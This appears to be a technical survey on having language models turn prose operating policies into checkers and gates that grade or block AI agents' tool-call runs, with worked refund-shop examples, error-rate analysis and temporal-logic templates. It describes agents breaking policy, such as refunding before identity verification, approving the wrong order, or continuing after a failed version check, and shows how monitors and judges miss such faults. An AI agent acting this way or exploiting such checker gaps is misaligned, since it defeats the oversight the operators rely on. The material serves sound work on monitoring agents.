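# Using language models to turn written operating policies into programs that check agents' runs

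## The written policy, the run and the checker

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are software functions for tasks such as looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out money. Companies that use agents to serve customers usually include a policy in the model's instructions. The policy is a set of operating rules in ordinary prose, much like an employee handbook. Compliance then depends on the model applying the right rule at the right moment, which it does not always do. Grading an agent therefore means comparing what it did with the policy.

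People can check a few dozen conversations against a written policy by hand. For thousands they need software, which cannot apply a handbook. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations write such manuals for human readers, while an agent's behaviour takes the form of a sequence of tool calls. Someone has to turn the prose into a checker, a program that reads the record of what the agent did and returns pass or fail, either for one requirement or for the whole policy. Increasingly, a second language model, the translator, does this.

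Checking only how a conversation ended misses a good deal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline agent in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Some of the agent's tools refuse requests that break the policy, but others, such as the cancellation tool, carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. In 78% of the failures observed with an inexpensive model, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a harder case in a simulated support desk. The agent can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. Its final reply is then identical to the one after a proper refund, so the skipped check shows up only in the record of the steps.

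### A run as data

A run is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and the messages exchanged with the customer. Many papers call it a trace or a trajectory. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a common format that stores each tool call as four items: the tool's name, the arguments passed to it, the result it returned, and the call's position in the sequence.

Take a shop whose support agent works under a policy of three clauses:

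- Verify the customer's identity before any refund (the identity clause).
- Refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval for that order (the approval clause).
- After a refund, send a confirmation email (the email clause).

In the following run the agent keeps to all of them. The tables leave out the messages.

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | get_order | order 4411 | customer 17, total $260 |
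| 1 | verify_identity | customer 17 | verified |
| 2 | request_approval | order 4411 | approved by supervisor |
| 3 | issue_refund | order 4411, $260 | refunded |
| 4 | send_email | customer 17, refund confirmation | sent |

Here is a violating run:

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | get_order | order 5902 | customer 23, total $340 |
| 1 | request_approval | order 5920 | approved by supervisor |
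| 2 | issue_refund | order 5902, $340 | refunded |
| 3 | verify_identity | customer 23 | verified |
| 4 | send_email | customer 23, refund confirmation | sent |

The agent called the same five tools, once each, and every call succeeded. But it verified the customer after paying, which breaks the identity clause. It also swapped two digits in the order number and obtained approval for a different order, which breaks the approval clause. A program that only checked for the names of the required tools would pass this run. To catch the violations, it has to compare the positions of the calls and match the order numbers. It also needs the results of the calls, because a call to verify_identity that returned "no match" would not have verified the customer.

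In the last example the customer only asks when the shop opens on Saturday:

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | get_opening_hours | Saturday | 9:00–17:00 |

No refund occurs, so no clause applies and the run is compliant. A careless translation of the identity clause, such as "verify_identity must appear in the run", would make the checker fail the agent even though it did nothing wrong.

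A checker does not always reach a verdict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models write checking programs, allows for a third outcome besides pass and fail: no valid decision, because the program is missing, crashes, runs out of time or returns something malformed. The paper also notes that a program that catches its own internal error and then returns "fail" has formally decided, though it may never have completed the check.

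A checker also can't use information that was never recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed stored runs from public agent-security benchmarks against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The stored runs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. One of the collections, AgentDojo, had no approval events, so every payment counted as unapproved, and the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. With records like these, a checker can't in practice decide whether a run followed the shop's approval clause, however good the translation. Without timestamps, it also couldn't check an email clause that added "within an hour".

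### Grading a finished run and blocking a call

The checkers described so far grade a run after it ends. The same kind of program can also act as a gate between the agent and its tools, blocking a forbidden call before it executes. Reddy and colleagues define such a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. If the gate rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the agent gets the reason in place of a result and may try something else.

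Either arrangement works for the identity and approval clauses, because everything they require has to happen before the refund. A gate would have stopped the violating run at position 2. The email clause can't be judged broken until the run has ended, because even in a compliant run the confirmation email is missing immediately after the refund and may still come at the next step. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules for both gating and grading, so they check obligations of this sort only on the finished run.

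Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. When a gate wrongly rejects a call, a customer may go without a refund. When a grader wrongly fails a run, the score is misleading. The harm can be worse in training. Yin and colleagues point out that developers also use such programs to decide which attempts earn a reward or enter the training data, and there a faulty checker keeps discarding good behaviour. The sensible response to a crash differs too. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the call through if the gate crashes, so as not to obstruct legitimate work. A grader that did the same would pass runs because of its own bugs.

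The translator can write its checker in several forms. A temporal formula is a logical statement about the order of events, such as "always, if a refund occurs, a successful identity check occurred earlier". A state machine reads the run event by event, moves between states such as "not yet verified" and "verified", and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. A rule set attaches conditions to each tool. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in its benchmark, giving the agent the constraints as prose and the grader the same constraints as code. A Python checker is an ordinary function that loops over the run and returns true or false.

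### Two kinds of error

Whatever its form, a checker can go wrong in two directions. A false rejection is a compliant run that it fails, like the opening-hours run under the careless rule above. A false acceptance is a violating run that it passes. Two rates measure how often it gets things right:

- acceptance rate = compliant runs passed ÷ all compliant runs
- rejection rate = violating runs failed ÷ all violating runs

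Neither rate means much without the other, because a program that fails every run has a rejection rate of 100%. This happens with real graders. When Mohammadi asked a small language model to judge 400 runs, 300 of which contained a fault, it flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones.

A less extreme case shows that how reliable a pass is depends on both rates and on how common violations were to begin with. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier examined 229 finished retail-service episodes. It rejected 83 of the 137 invalid episodes (61%) and accepted 76 of the 92 correct ones (83%). Of the 130 episodes it accepted, 54 were invalid, so a pass was wrong about two times in five.

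"False positive" has two opposite meanings in the papers, depending on what the researchers set out to detect.

| What happens | Plain name | If a violation is the "positive" | If a valid run is the "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliant run fails | false rejection | false positive | false negative |
| A violating run passes | false acceptance | false negative | false positive |

Work on monitoring and guardrails mostly treats the violation as the positive. *ActPlane* (2026) defines a false positive as a compliant case that the system wrongly reported or blocked, and Mohammadi and Kekatos and colleagues also treat violations as positives. Yin and colleagues instead treat the valid solution as the positive, so their "true positive rate" is the rate at which valid solutions are accepted, and their false positives are bad solutions that were accepted. A low false-positive rate can therefore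 mean either that a checker rarely flags compliant runs or that it rarely misses violations.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a system judges single calls or whole runs. Some systems judge every call and fail the run if any call fails. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) calculates that if each of *n* calls independently has a probability *p* of a false alarm, a compliant run fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 15 calls, about the average in the paper's runs, a false-alarm rate of 1% per call becomes 14% per run. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a language model that makes occasional errors, but a poor one for a fixed program. A mistaken rule in a program causes a false alarm on every run of a certain kind and none on other runs.

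### Why a fixed program

A language model can also judge a run directly, by reading the policy and the run and giving a verdict, without the policy first being translated into a program. Many evaluations use a model judge in this way. The main complaint is that its verdicts are inconsistent. A deterministic program always returns the same answer for the same run, but model judges often do not, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove chance from the model's choice of words. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four judges identical inputs ten times and found that between 0.13% and roughly 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. His judges rated chat answers, all on one cloud platform, so the numbers need not carry over to agent runs. Mohammadi tested judges on agent runs, then repeated the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version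 of the software that serves the model. The judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply gave the same verdict in 289 of 400 cases. The judge with instructions to check every step gave the same verdict in 392, which many users would find tolerable.

A judge model's verdicts can also drift when the policy is reworded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, had three annotators certify the equivalence, and gave four small judge models the same agent runs under both wordings. Up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped, beyond the flips that plain reruns produced. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, so this argument for using a program may weaken as judges improve. Rewording the policy cannot change a finished program's verdicts, but the translator may write a different program for the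 new text. If the program is kept fixed, wording can affect verdicts only during translation, when a person can still review the result.

Programs are also attractive because engineers can inspect them. An engineer can find the line that handles approvals and see whether it compares order numbers. A judge's written reasoning is harder to check. Mohammadi's step-checking judge reviewed all six steps of one run, called the procedure correct and reported no fault with 0.92 confidence, although the agent's reply claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. A fixed test exposed a judge's errors in *PROBE* (2026), which trained an auditor model to provoke policy violations in other agents. During training, the judge's count of changes made without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check for the same violation confirmed none of them.

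Programs also check runs much faster than model judges do. Mohammadi's judge took about ten seconds per run on a workstation, while his rules took almost no time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared a model that verifies each state-changing call with a compiled gate. The model added 74% to the running time of their simulations, while the gate decided in microseconds. The difference grows when the policy changes, because a judge must then reread every stored run, and *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that runs are often tens of thousands of tokens long. Rerunning a program over the same archive takes almost no time.

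A program is still the worse grader in some respects. On Mohammadi's support desk, the eight fixed rules caught 67% of the faults and the step-checking judge caught 86%, and neither raised a false alarm on the 100 clean runs. The rules could not catch invented promises in the reply because none of them checked the reply, though the judge caught few of those promises either. The rules also missed cases where the agent fetched the order a second time instead of the refund policy. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the tools to be used in a set sequence. It caught all 50 of those cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a live agent in which the original rules had found nothing wrong.

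The larger difficulty is that the program may not mean the same as the policy, and a fixed program repeats any translation mistake on every run. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the resulting rule blocked every tool for customers who had not yet authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Used as a gate, this rule permanently blocks the agent. Used as a grader, it would fail any agent that correctly began by looking the customer up. Rules written by hand can also be wrong. Of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues tested, one was right all 161 times it rejected a call, while another was right in 5% of its rejections. Anand and colleagues do not assume that a model's checks are correct. They have the model describe the same passage of the manual a second time, independently, and search for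 runs on which the two versions disagree.

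## Splitting the policy into checkable clauses

Some differences in meaning between a policy and its checker arise before the translator writes any code. Policy documents mix rules with background, pack several requirements into one sentence and use words, such as "recently", that match nothing in the record of a run. Preparing such a document for translation takes five steps:

1. Cut the document into single requirements and keep the source sentence with each.
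2. Mark each requirement as checkable from the run, checkable with outside data, or not checkable.
3. Fix the vocabulary, which is the list of actions, arguments and conditions that a checker may refer to, from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
4. Require the translator to answer "unsupported" when that vocabulary cannot express a clause.
5. Keep a coverage table that leads from every sentence of the document to its check.

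Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that works in nearly this order. According to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product splits a document into rules about particular tools and sets aside any rules that Dogwood, AWS's policy language, cannot express. It translates the rest, and a compiler then checks the syntax and every name.

The refund policy in the previous section needs little splitting because its three clauses are already separate. Suppose the shop adds a fourth sentence: "Do not refund customers on the fraud list, and be patient with everyone." That sentence contains two requirements that need very different treatment.

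### Cutting the document

The result depends on how much text the model is given at a time. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, compared three sizes of input on laws and corporate standards, and whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences gave few duplicates but lost qualifiers in the surrounding sentences. If the shop had written "Some refunds exceed $200. A supervisor must approve these", the second sentence alone would yield an approval rule with no threshold. With a sliding window, which adds the neighbouring sentences to each one, the model restated the same rule several times.

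Their pipeline can also filter the text first, keeping only sentences with words that signal a duty, an exception or a deadline. This saves money, but it can drop obligations that lack such words. It might drop the shop's identity clause, for example, which is a bare instruction to verify.

Datla and colleagues took four documents and counted what remained after each stage. The candidates are passages likely to contain a rule, and one passage can yield several rules.

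| Document | Candidate passages | Extracted rules | Unique rules | Testable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 21 | 63 | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework profiles | 60 | 122 | 117 | 51 (44%) |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 56 | 94 | 77 | 66 (86%) |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 88 | 196 | 140 | 105 (75%) |

The paper's totals are higher than the sums of these rows (276 candidates, 522 extracted rules and 427 unique ones), apparently because they include a fifth document that the table leaves out.

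To check whether the pipeline's rules were right, two annotators independently extracted rules from each passage by hand, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule, with a kappa of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less on whom a rule applied to (0.63 on a similar scale). The pipeline produced at least one matching rule for 55% of the annotators' passages in the AI Act and for 71% to 76% in the other documents. The researchers also compared the rules field by field, mostly by having a language model score their similarity from 0 to 1, and the averages fell between 0.24 and 0.30. Passages that the pipeline missed may lower these averages, but the match is loose even allowing for that. The abstract's claim that the rules closely match human baselines fits how well the pipeline finds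 rules much better than how well it writes them.

Datla and colleagues also report that extraction weakens or drops qualifiers, loses exceptions nested inside other exceptions, and uses fixed fields that blur the differences between "may", "should" and "shall". The last problem is serious for a grader, because if the shop's policy only recommended a confirmation email and the extracted rule required one, the checker would fail compliant runs.

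### Sorting by evidence

A rule counts as testable in the table if a language model judged that an objective pass-or-fail test exists for it. The label's reliability is hard to judge, because its reported accuracy is identical to the coverage figure for every document. A testable rule may also need evidence that no run contains. The pipeline names the evidence for each rule, such as a system's inputs and outputs, its logs, its configuration, its code repository or a signed statement from a responsible person. It listed inputs and outputs for only 45 of the 239 testable rules. These documents address whole organisations, whereas an agent's operating manual mostly covers actions the agent takes through tools, so a larger share of the manual's testable rules should be checkable from inputs and outputs.

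A program can check the identity, approval and email clauses in the shop's policy from the run alone. For the fraud-list requirement, the run shows the customer's number, but the checker also needs the list as it stood when the agent paid. No program can test patience directly, so a human reviewer or a model judge checks that requirement.

AWS gives examples of rules that its tool should set aside. One requires agents to act in the customer's best financial interest, which puts no condition on any action. Another requires the agent to redact Social Security numbers before a note is stored, but Dogwood can only permit or deny a call, not alter it. A third bans wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays, which the language can't express because it has no calendar. The last caps a customer's daily transfers across all conversations, but the tool has access to only one conversation.

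Some of these obstacles come from the gate rather than the rule. A Python grader could load a holiday calendar, and it could check after the run whether the stored note still contained the number. The marks in step 2 therefore hold for one kind of checker with one set of records, and a team that changes either has to sort the clauses again.

### Closed and free vocabularies

A closed vocabulary limits the checker to names that the tools already define. For the shop, these are actions such as verify_identity and issue_refund, with their arguments and results. Listing them shows that the refund tool takes an order number, while the identity tool takes a customer number. To decide whether the agent verified the right person, the checker must therefore know whose order it was. Within the run, only the result of get_order provides this. If the agent never looked up the order, the checker needs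 the shop's order database.

AWS's *Schema constraints* shows how narrow such a list can be. Cedar is an AWS policy language that evaluates each call separately. Software builds its vocabulary from the tools' published descriptions, turning each tool into an action and giving each argument a type. Policy writers cannot define new kinds of things, and they can refer only to the caller's identity and the inputs of the current call. A translator working within that list could compare a refund with $200 but could not state the identity clause, which concerns an earlier call.

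Closing the vocabulary mainly helps by making the output well formed. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) used a model to translate 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems into access rules. The model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and a grammar blocked any output outside the template. Every output compiled with the grammar, while 4.5% failed to compile without it, some because they contained invented fields or made a resource the subject of a rule. But the grammar barely changed the share of outputs that exactly matched the human annotation, from 44.1% to 44.5%.

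Exact match counts even a difference between "appointment_detail" and "appointment_details" as an error, so Habib and colleagues also compared each output with its source sentence, without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful. In 18 of the 31 errors, the sentence stated a permission or a duty, but the model recorded only that one thing was part of another. The template allowed such entries, so no format check could catch these errors.

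Clauses that fit none of the permitted terms do worse. Habib and colleagues compared their system with Code4Policy, an earlier system whose template has no place for obligations of the form "when this happens, do that". Code4Policy got every sentence containing such an obligation wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for a product that checks chatbot answers against company rules, warns that if the vocabulary makes "veteran" and "teacher" alternative values of customer type, a customer who is both produces a contradiction.

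The alternative is to let the translator name whatever conditions it needs. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that guards groups of agents. From the instruction not to publish sensitive information, its translator derives two conditions, sensitive_info and publish_content, and a rule that they must not both be true. This fits the policy closely, but no tool reports whether a text is sensitive, so a language model decides during the run whether each condition is true. The rule is a fixed program, but relying on a model's judgments for its inputs can bring back much of the inconsistency the program was meant to remove. The paper evaluates the guard as a whole and does not report the translation's accuracy separately.

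The fraud-list requirement shows how each kind of vocabulary tends to fail. With a free vocabulary, the translator can write a condition called on_fraud_list that sounds right but doesn't refer to anything. With a closed vocabulary, it may use the closest available term and treat a successful verify_identity as proof that the customer is in good standing.

### Inducing a vocabulary from the document

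In *Doc2Spec* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model first derives a vocabulary from the document and must then write rules using only that vocabulary. The documents describe software functions in three digital-token standards, two Rust libraries and two Java libraries. The model starts by finding the functions, their attributes (such as argument names) and the sentences that constrain them. It then goes through those sentences one at a time and identifies "sorts", the paper's term for the kinds of things they mention, such as memory pointers. Each prompt contains the sorts found so far, and the model may add another only if the existing ones cannot express the sentence.

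A second pass collects predicates in the same way. A predicate is a statement about those things that is either true or false, such as AllocatedByAllocator(Pointer, Allocator). The researchers supply the rest of the grammar, a template in which each rule checks one predicate, optionally under a condition built with "and", "or" and "not". Finally, the model formalises every sentence, and an ordinary parser sends back anything the grammar does not permit. For the shop, this procedure might produce the predicate IdentityVerified(Customer) and reuse it when a later paragraph mentions "authenticated" customers. A model translating each sentence afresh could easily invent a second name for the same predicate.

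Xia and colleagues compared every formalised rule with its source by hand. With the induced grammar, an average of 71% of the rules the model wrote were correct, up from 44% without it, and the model captured 74% of the rules in the documents, up from 63%. They also ran the rules for the token standards against 40 real contracts, and false alarms fell from 343 to 51. When the model had to name the whole vocabulary in a single prompt instead of working sentence by sentence, many entries were malformed and far fewer rules survived.

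Rules written within an expert's handmade grammar were still much more accurate. On the three token standards, 94% to 100% of them were right, compared with 54% to 79% of those written within induced grammars. The template also cannot express the order of events, so it could not represent "before any refund". In addition, a vocabulary drawn from the document may not correspond to anything a program can observe. One token standard requires the sender to be authorised but lets each implementer decide how to test this, so the model wrote a predicate called AuthorizationCondition and left it undefined. For an agent's policy, someone would still have to define IdentityVerified as a verify_identity call that returned "verified".

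### The "unsupported" answer

A translator that must return a check for every clause will return one even for "be patient with everyone", perhaps a search for the word "please". AWS separates out rules that can't be expressed as policies before translation, because they could otherwise become policies that pass validation but enforce the wrong thing. Its tool returns the finished policies and a separate list of rules labelled untranslatable, which the policy's owner can rewrite, move to another control or leave to people.

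Filtering policies before translating them affects how to interpret the success rate. In *ActPlane*, a model translated 607 policies for coding agents, and the compiler accepted a rule for every one by the second attempt. The researchers had already selected those 607 as enforceable by an operating system, so the model rarely had reason to decline. The compiler's acceptance also shows only that a rule is well formed.

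Part of a clause can be unsupported while the rest translates easily. Habib and colleagues exported their rules to a reference program for access control that cannot evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes". The ordinary export kept that condition only as a comment, so the program granted the permission at all times. Losing conditions in this way made 98 of 715 permissions broader than the policy. A stricter export withheld those permissions and listed them, with their conditions and source sentences, for another program to check. The shop's translator should likewise return "unsupported" for the whole approval clause if the record contains no approvals, as with the stored AgentDojo runs.

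### The coverage table

After these steps the shop has the following table.

| Source sentence | Requirement | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity before any refund. | A successful verify_identity for the order's customer comes before each issue_refund | Run | Identity check |
| Refunds over $200 need a supervisor's approval for that order. | An approved request_approval for the same order comes before the refund | Run | Approval check, two questions open |
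| After a refund, send a confirmation email. | A send_email with a refund confirmation follows each issue_refund | Run | Email check |
| Do not refund customers on the fraud list … | No issue_refund for a listed customer | Outside data | Unsupported until the shop supplies the list |
| … and be patient with everyone. | None that a program can test | None | Human review |

The table is worth keeping for its last two rows. Without them, a report that an agent passed all checks would seem to show that the agent complied with the whole policy.

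AWS generates something similar for its answer-checking product. It numbers the statements in the source document, links each one to the rules based on it, and adds a coverage score and an accuracy score. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents these links as a way for users to check formal rules against text they already know.

Simple software checks can help fill gaps in the table. One check by Habib and colleagues flags any sentence that contains a word like "must" or "may" but yielded no duty or permission. Removing duplicates can reduce coverage. In Datla and colleagues' test with GPT-5-mini, the share of passages with a matching rule fell from 94% to 89% after the pipeline merged similar rules, although it rose slightly with an older model. Their example of a good merge is debatable because it combines a duty to verify that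 other data would not suffice with a duty to record why alternatives would not work, and an organisation could do either without the other.

A table can match every clause to a check and still contain wrong checks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated the airline policy of τ²-bench into rules five times. Their pipeline numbered the requirements and confirmed that every requirement had a rule and every rule had a requirement. They then used the five versions as gates on three tasks that had played no part in the translation. The agent completed between 67% and 100% of its trials, depending on the version. Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the gate wrongly blocked, mainly because the rules required a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation. The policy requires one only when the customer relies on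 travel insurance rather than on other grounds for cancelling.

Splitting a policy into single requirements removes the "and" or "or" that joined them, which makes it easy to combine them wrongly. A table for such a policy needs a column for how the requirements combine.

### Questions the policy leaves open

One of the approval clause's two open questions is whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. Suppose the agent pays a verified customer two $150 refunds on one order without approval. The run complies if the limit applies to each refund, but if it applies to the order, the second refund needed a supervisor's approval because it brought the total to $300. With a per-refund limit, an agent could avoid approval by splitting large refunds.

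The other question is whether approval from an earlier conversation counts. A supervisor approves a $260 refund on Monday, and the agent pays it on Tuesday in a new conversation, so Tuesday's run contains no approval. If approval has to occur in the same conversation, the run fails. If Monday's approval counts, the checker needs the shop's approval records, and the clause changes from "checkable from the run" to "checkable with outside data".

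AWS's guide translates almost the same rule: "A refund of more than $500 requires a supervisor's approval for that charge", with the approval given within the last 30 minutes. The generated policy compares $500 with the amount of the current call, so two $300 refunds on one charge pass without approval. It also searches only the current session, so an approval given ten minutes earlier in another session does not count. The accompanying explanation does not present either of these as a choice of interpretation. The guide does point out such a choice for another rule, which caps the amount "transferred" in 12 hours. The cap could include or exclude failed transfers, and the tool counted every attempt. AWS considers that the safer reading, but the generated policy does not mention the alternative.

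Studies of related tasks report the same behaviour. Saparina and Lapata's *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) finds that language models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request without mentioning it. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, finds this to be the most common failure when the agent has only one turn. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" a dataset simply deletes every row with a missing value. Neither paper tests policy translation, but a model that receives a policy document and returns a program is in much the same position as a single-turn agent.

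The remedy is to have the model list the policy's ambiguities before any code is written. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool that does this for data analysis. For each ambiguous phrase, the model writes an explanation of why it matters, a question and two possible readings. For the shop, the entry on "refunds over $200" would explain that the handling of split refunds depends on this phrase, and would include the question of whether the limit applies to each payment or to the order's total. Some of the tool's reports included questions the task description had already answered, and their usefulness varied between models, over ten runs each, so a person should still read the policy for questions the model missed.

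Saparina and Lapata propose giving an answer for every reading. A translator could likewise write one checker for each reading. Running both checkers on recorded runs would show the shop how often the choice of reading changes a verdict.

The policy's owner should make this decision and record it in the policy's text: "Once refunds on an order total more than $200, a supervisor must have approved them, in this conversation or an earlier one." If the owner tells only the translator, the checker will grade the agent on a rule the agent was never given.

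## Translating clauses into temporal formulas

Once the shop has its coverage table, the translator can turn the checkable rows into formulas, often in linear temporal logic. Computer scientists have used this language since the late 1970s to state requirements for software and networks. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its original form describes systems that never stop, so grading an agent's run requires a version for finite runs, in which anything required must happen by the last event.

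### The operators

A formula is either true or false at each position in a run, and the run satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 0. In the table, A and B can be statements about one event, such as "this call is a refund", or smaller formulas.

| Operator | Symbol | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| always A | G A | A is true at *i* and at every later position |
| eventually A | F A | A is true at *i* or at some later position |
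| A until B (strong) | A U B | B is true at some position *j*, no earlier than *i*, and A is true at every position from *i* up to the one before *j* |
| A until B (weak) | A W B | A U B is true, or A is true at every position from *i* to the end |
| at some earlier point, A | O A | A is true at some position before *i* |

Many papers use □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A → B means "if A, then B". It is false only where A is true and B is false, so it is true wherever A is false.

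Some formulas mean different things on endless and finished runs. On an endless run, G F email ("always eventually an email") requires emails to keep being sent forever. On a finished run, it is true exactly when the last event is an email, because no later event can satisfy "eventually" at the last position.

### The refund clauses as formulas

Suppose that the $200 limit applies to each refund. The approval clause then becomes:

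- For every order *o*: G (refund of more than $200 on *o* → O approval for *o*)

"Approval for *o*" means a request_approval call with argument *o* that returned an approval. The variable *o* appears on both sides of the arrow, so the approval must be for the same order as the refund. To evaluate such a formula, Elkoussy and Perez collect the values that occur in the run, substitute each one for the variable and check every resulting copy. The violating run from the first section contains two order numbers, 5902 and 5920. The copy for 5920 is true because the agent never refunded that order, but the copy for 5902 is false because no approval for 5902 comes before the refund at position 2. The run therefore fails.

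Without the variable, the formula would be G (refund of more than $200 → O approval). The violating run satisfies this formula because the agent obtained an approval at position 1, but for the wrong order. Plain linear temporal logic has no variables, so it can link the approval to the refund only if someone defines a condition such as "approved for the order being refunded" and writes code to compute it.

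The identity clause takes two earlier events, the lookup that names the order's customer and the identity check itself:

- For every order *o*: G (refund on *o* → for some customer *c*, O (get_order for *o* returned *c*) and O (verify_identity for *c* returned "verified"))

If the agent never looked up the order, this formula fails the run, even if the agent verified the right person. A translator could instead write "for every customer *c* that get_order returned for *o*, the agent verified *c* earlier". That version passes a run with no lookup, even if the agent verified nobody. Unless the checker can read the shop's order database, the choice between "some" and "every" determines whether it wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts some of these runs.

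The email clause looks forward:

- For every customer *c*: G (refund to *c* → F refund confirmation sent to *c*)

The checker again needs the result of get_order to find *c*. The email tool in the example takes no order number, so if a customer receives two refunds, a single email sent after both satisfies the formula. A shop that wants an email for each refund would have to state this in its policy and include the order number in the email's arguments.

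All three formulas are true on the compliant run. On the violating run, only the email formula is true. On the opening-hours run, all three are true because no refund occurs.

### Strong until where the policy means weak until

A translator could also phrase the identity clause as "no refund until verified" and write it with strong until: (not refund) U verified. For simplicity, leave out the customer numbers. The formula gives the right verdict on both runs that contain a refund:

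| Run | Strong until | Weak until | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant refund (verified at 1, refund at 3) | pass | pass | pass |
| Violating refund (refund at 2, verified at 3) | fail | fail | fail |
| Opening hours (one lookup) | fail | pass | pass |

The opening-hours run has a single event, the call to get_opening_hours at position 0. Strong until is true only if the agent has verified the customer at some position. That never happens in this run, so the formula is false and the checker fails the agent, even though it only answered a question about Saturday. Weak until is also true if no refund occurs at any position, so it is true of this run.

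This mistake is easy to miss in testing. Someone who collects runs to test a refund rule will mostly collect refunds, and the two formulas usually agree on those. A gate that blocks a call only when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy would not reveal the mistake either, because the agent could still verify the customer before the run ends. The false rejections begin when the shop uses the same formula to grade finished runs, and they affect every conversation that didn't need a verification.

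The translator can avoid the choice by using the past operator O. As long as each position holds one call, G (refund → O verified) accepts the same runs as the version with weak until.

### Templates

A template is a formula with blanks. Three of them cover most of the shop's policy:

- Absence of A: G (not A). The agent never refunds a customer on the fraud list.
- Precedence, A only after B: G (A → O B). The agent refunds only after verifying.
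- Response, B after every A: G (A → F B). A confirmation email follows each refund.

With templates, the translator chooses a form and fills in the blanks. Whoever wrote the template has already decided how to nest the operators and which "until" to use, which are decisions models make poorly. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating single English sentences into plain linear temporal logic. The models' statements about single events overlapped with the reference answers by 57%, but their operators agreed in only 37% of cases, and the overall structure matched in 19%. Most of the errors were in the scope or nesting of operators, and the models sometimes wrote "eventually" for "always".

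*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that relies on templates and generates no text. A small classifier reads an instruction for a robot and answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid and, if so, which one. Ordinary software then inserts the answers into ready-made formulas, so every output is well formed. However, the translator can only produce formulas that its templates cover, and it gets any instruction outside that range wrong no matter how well the classifier reads it. For deeply nested instructions, the researchers therefore built another version that chooses the formula's symbols one level at a time.

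A translator can also fill in a template's blanks incorrectly. If it swaps the two entries in the precedence template, it gets "verify only after a refund", which is well formed but reverses the order the policy requires.

### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of templates on agents' runs. It checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors publish for agents to load. A skill's documentation often contains rules. One Databricks skill, for example, requires the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line tool is missing or older than a certain version. VIGIL turns this into a precedence rule that requires a successful version check before any Databricks command. In one run, the agent broke the rule by continuing after the check did not return the required version. The rule is a little stricter than the instruction,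 because an agent that had a recent enough version but never checked it would also break the rule.

VIGIL first converts the run into a list of events. Each event has an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output. VIGIL records a file read as the same action whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool call. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then drafts rules from the skill's documentation, using six forms. The examples below apply these forms to a shop.

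| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never occurs | No refund to a listed customer |
| Precedence | A occurs only after B | No refund before verification |
| Response | B follows every A | An email after each refund |
| Bounded response | B follows every A within a set number of events | The email is one of the next two events |
| Resolution | Each A already meets condition B, or a B or another A follows | The last delivery address that the agent enters is valid |
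| Until | After A, C may not occur before B | Once a dispute opens, no refund before it closes |

The "until" form behaves like a weak until, since it doesn't require B to occur. Resolution checks only the final state, so an agent that enters an invalid address and then corrects it passes. For a rule that fits none of the six forms, the model may freely combine "always", "and", "not", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point". A variable can require two events to share the same value, as in the approval clause.

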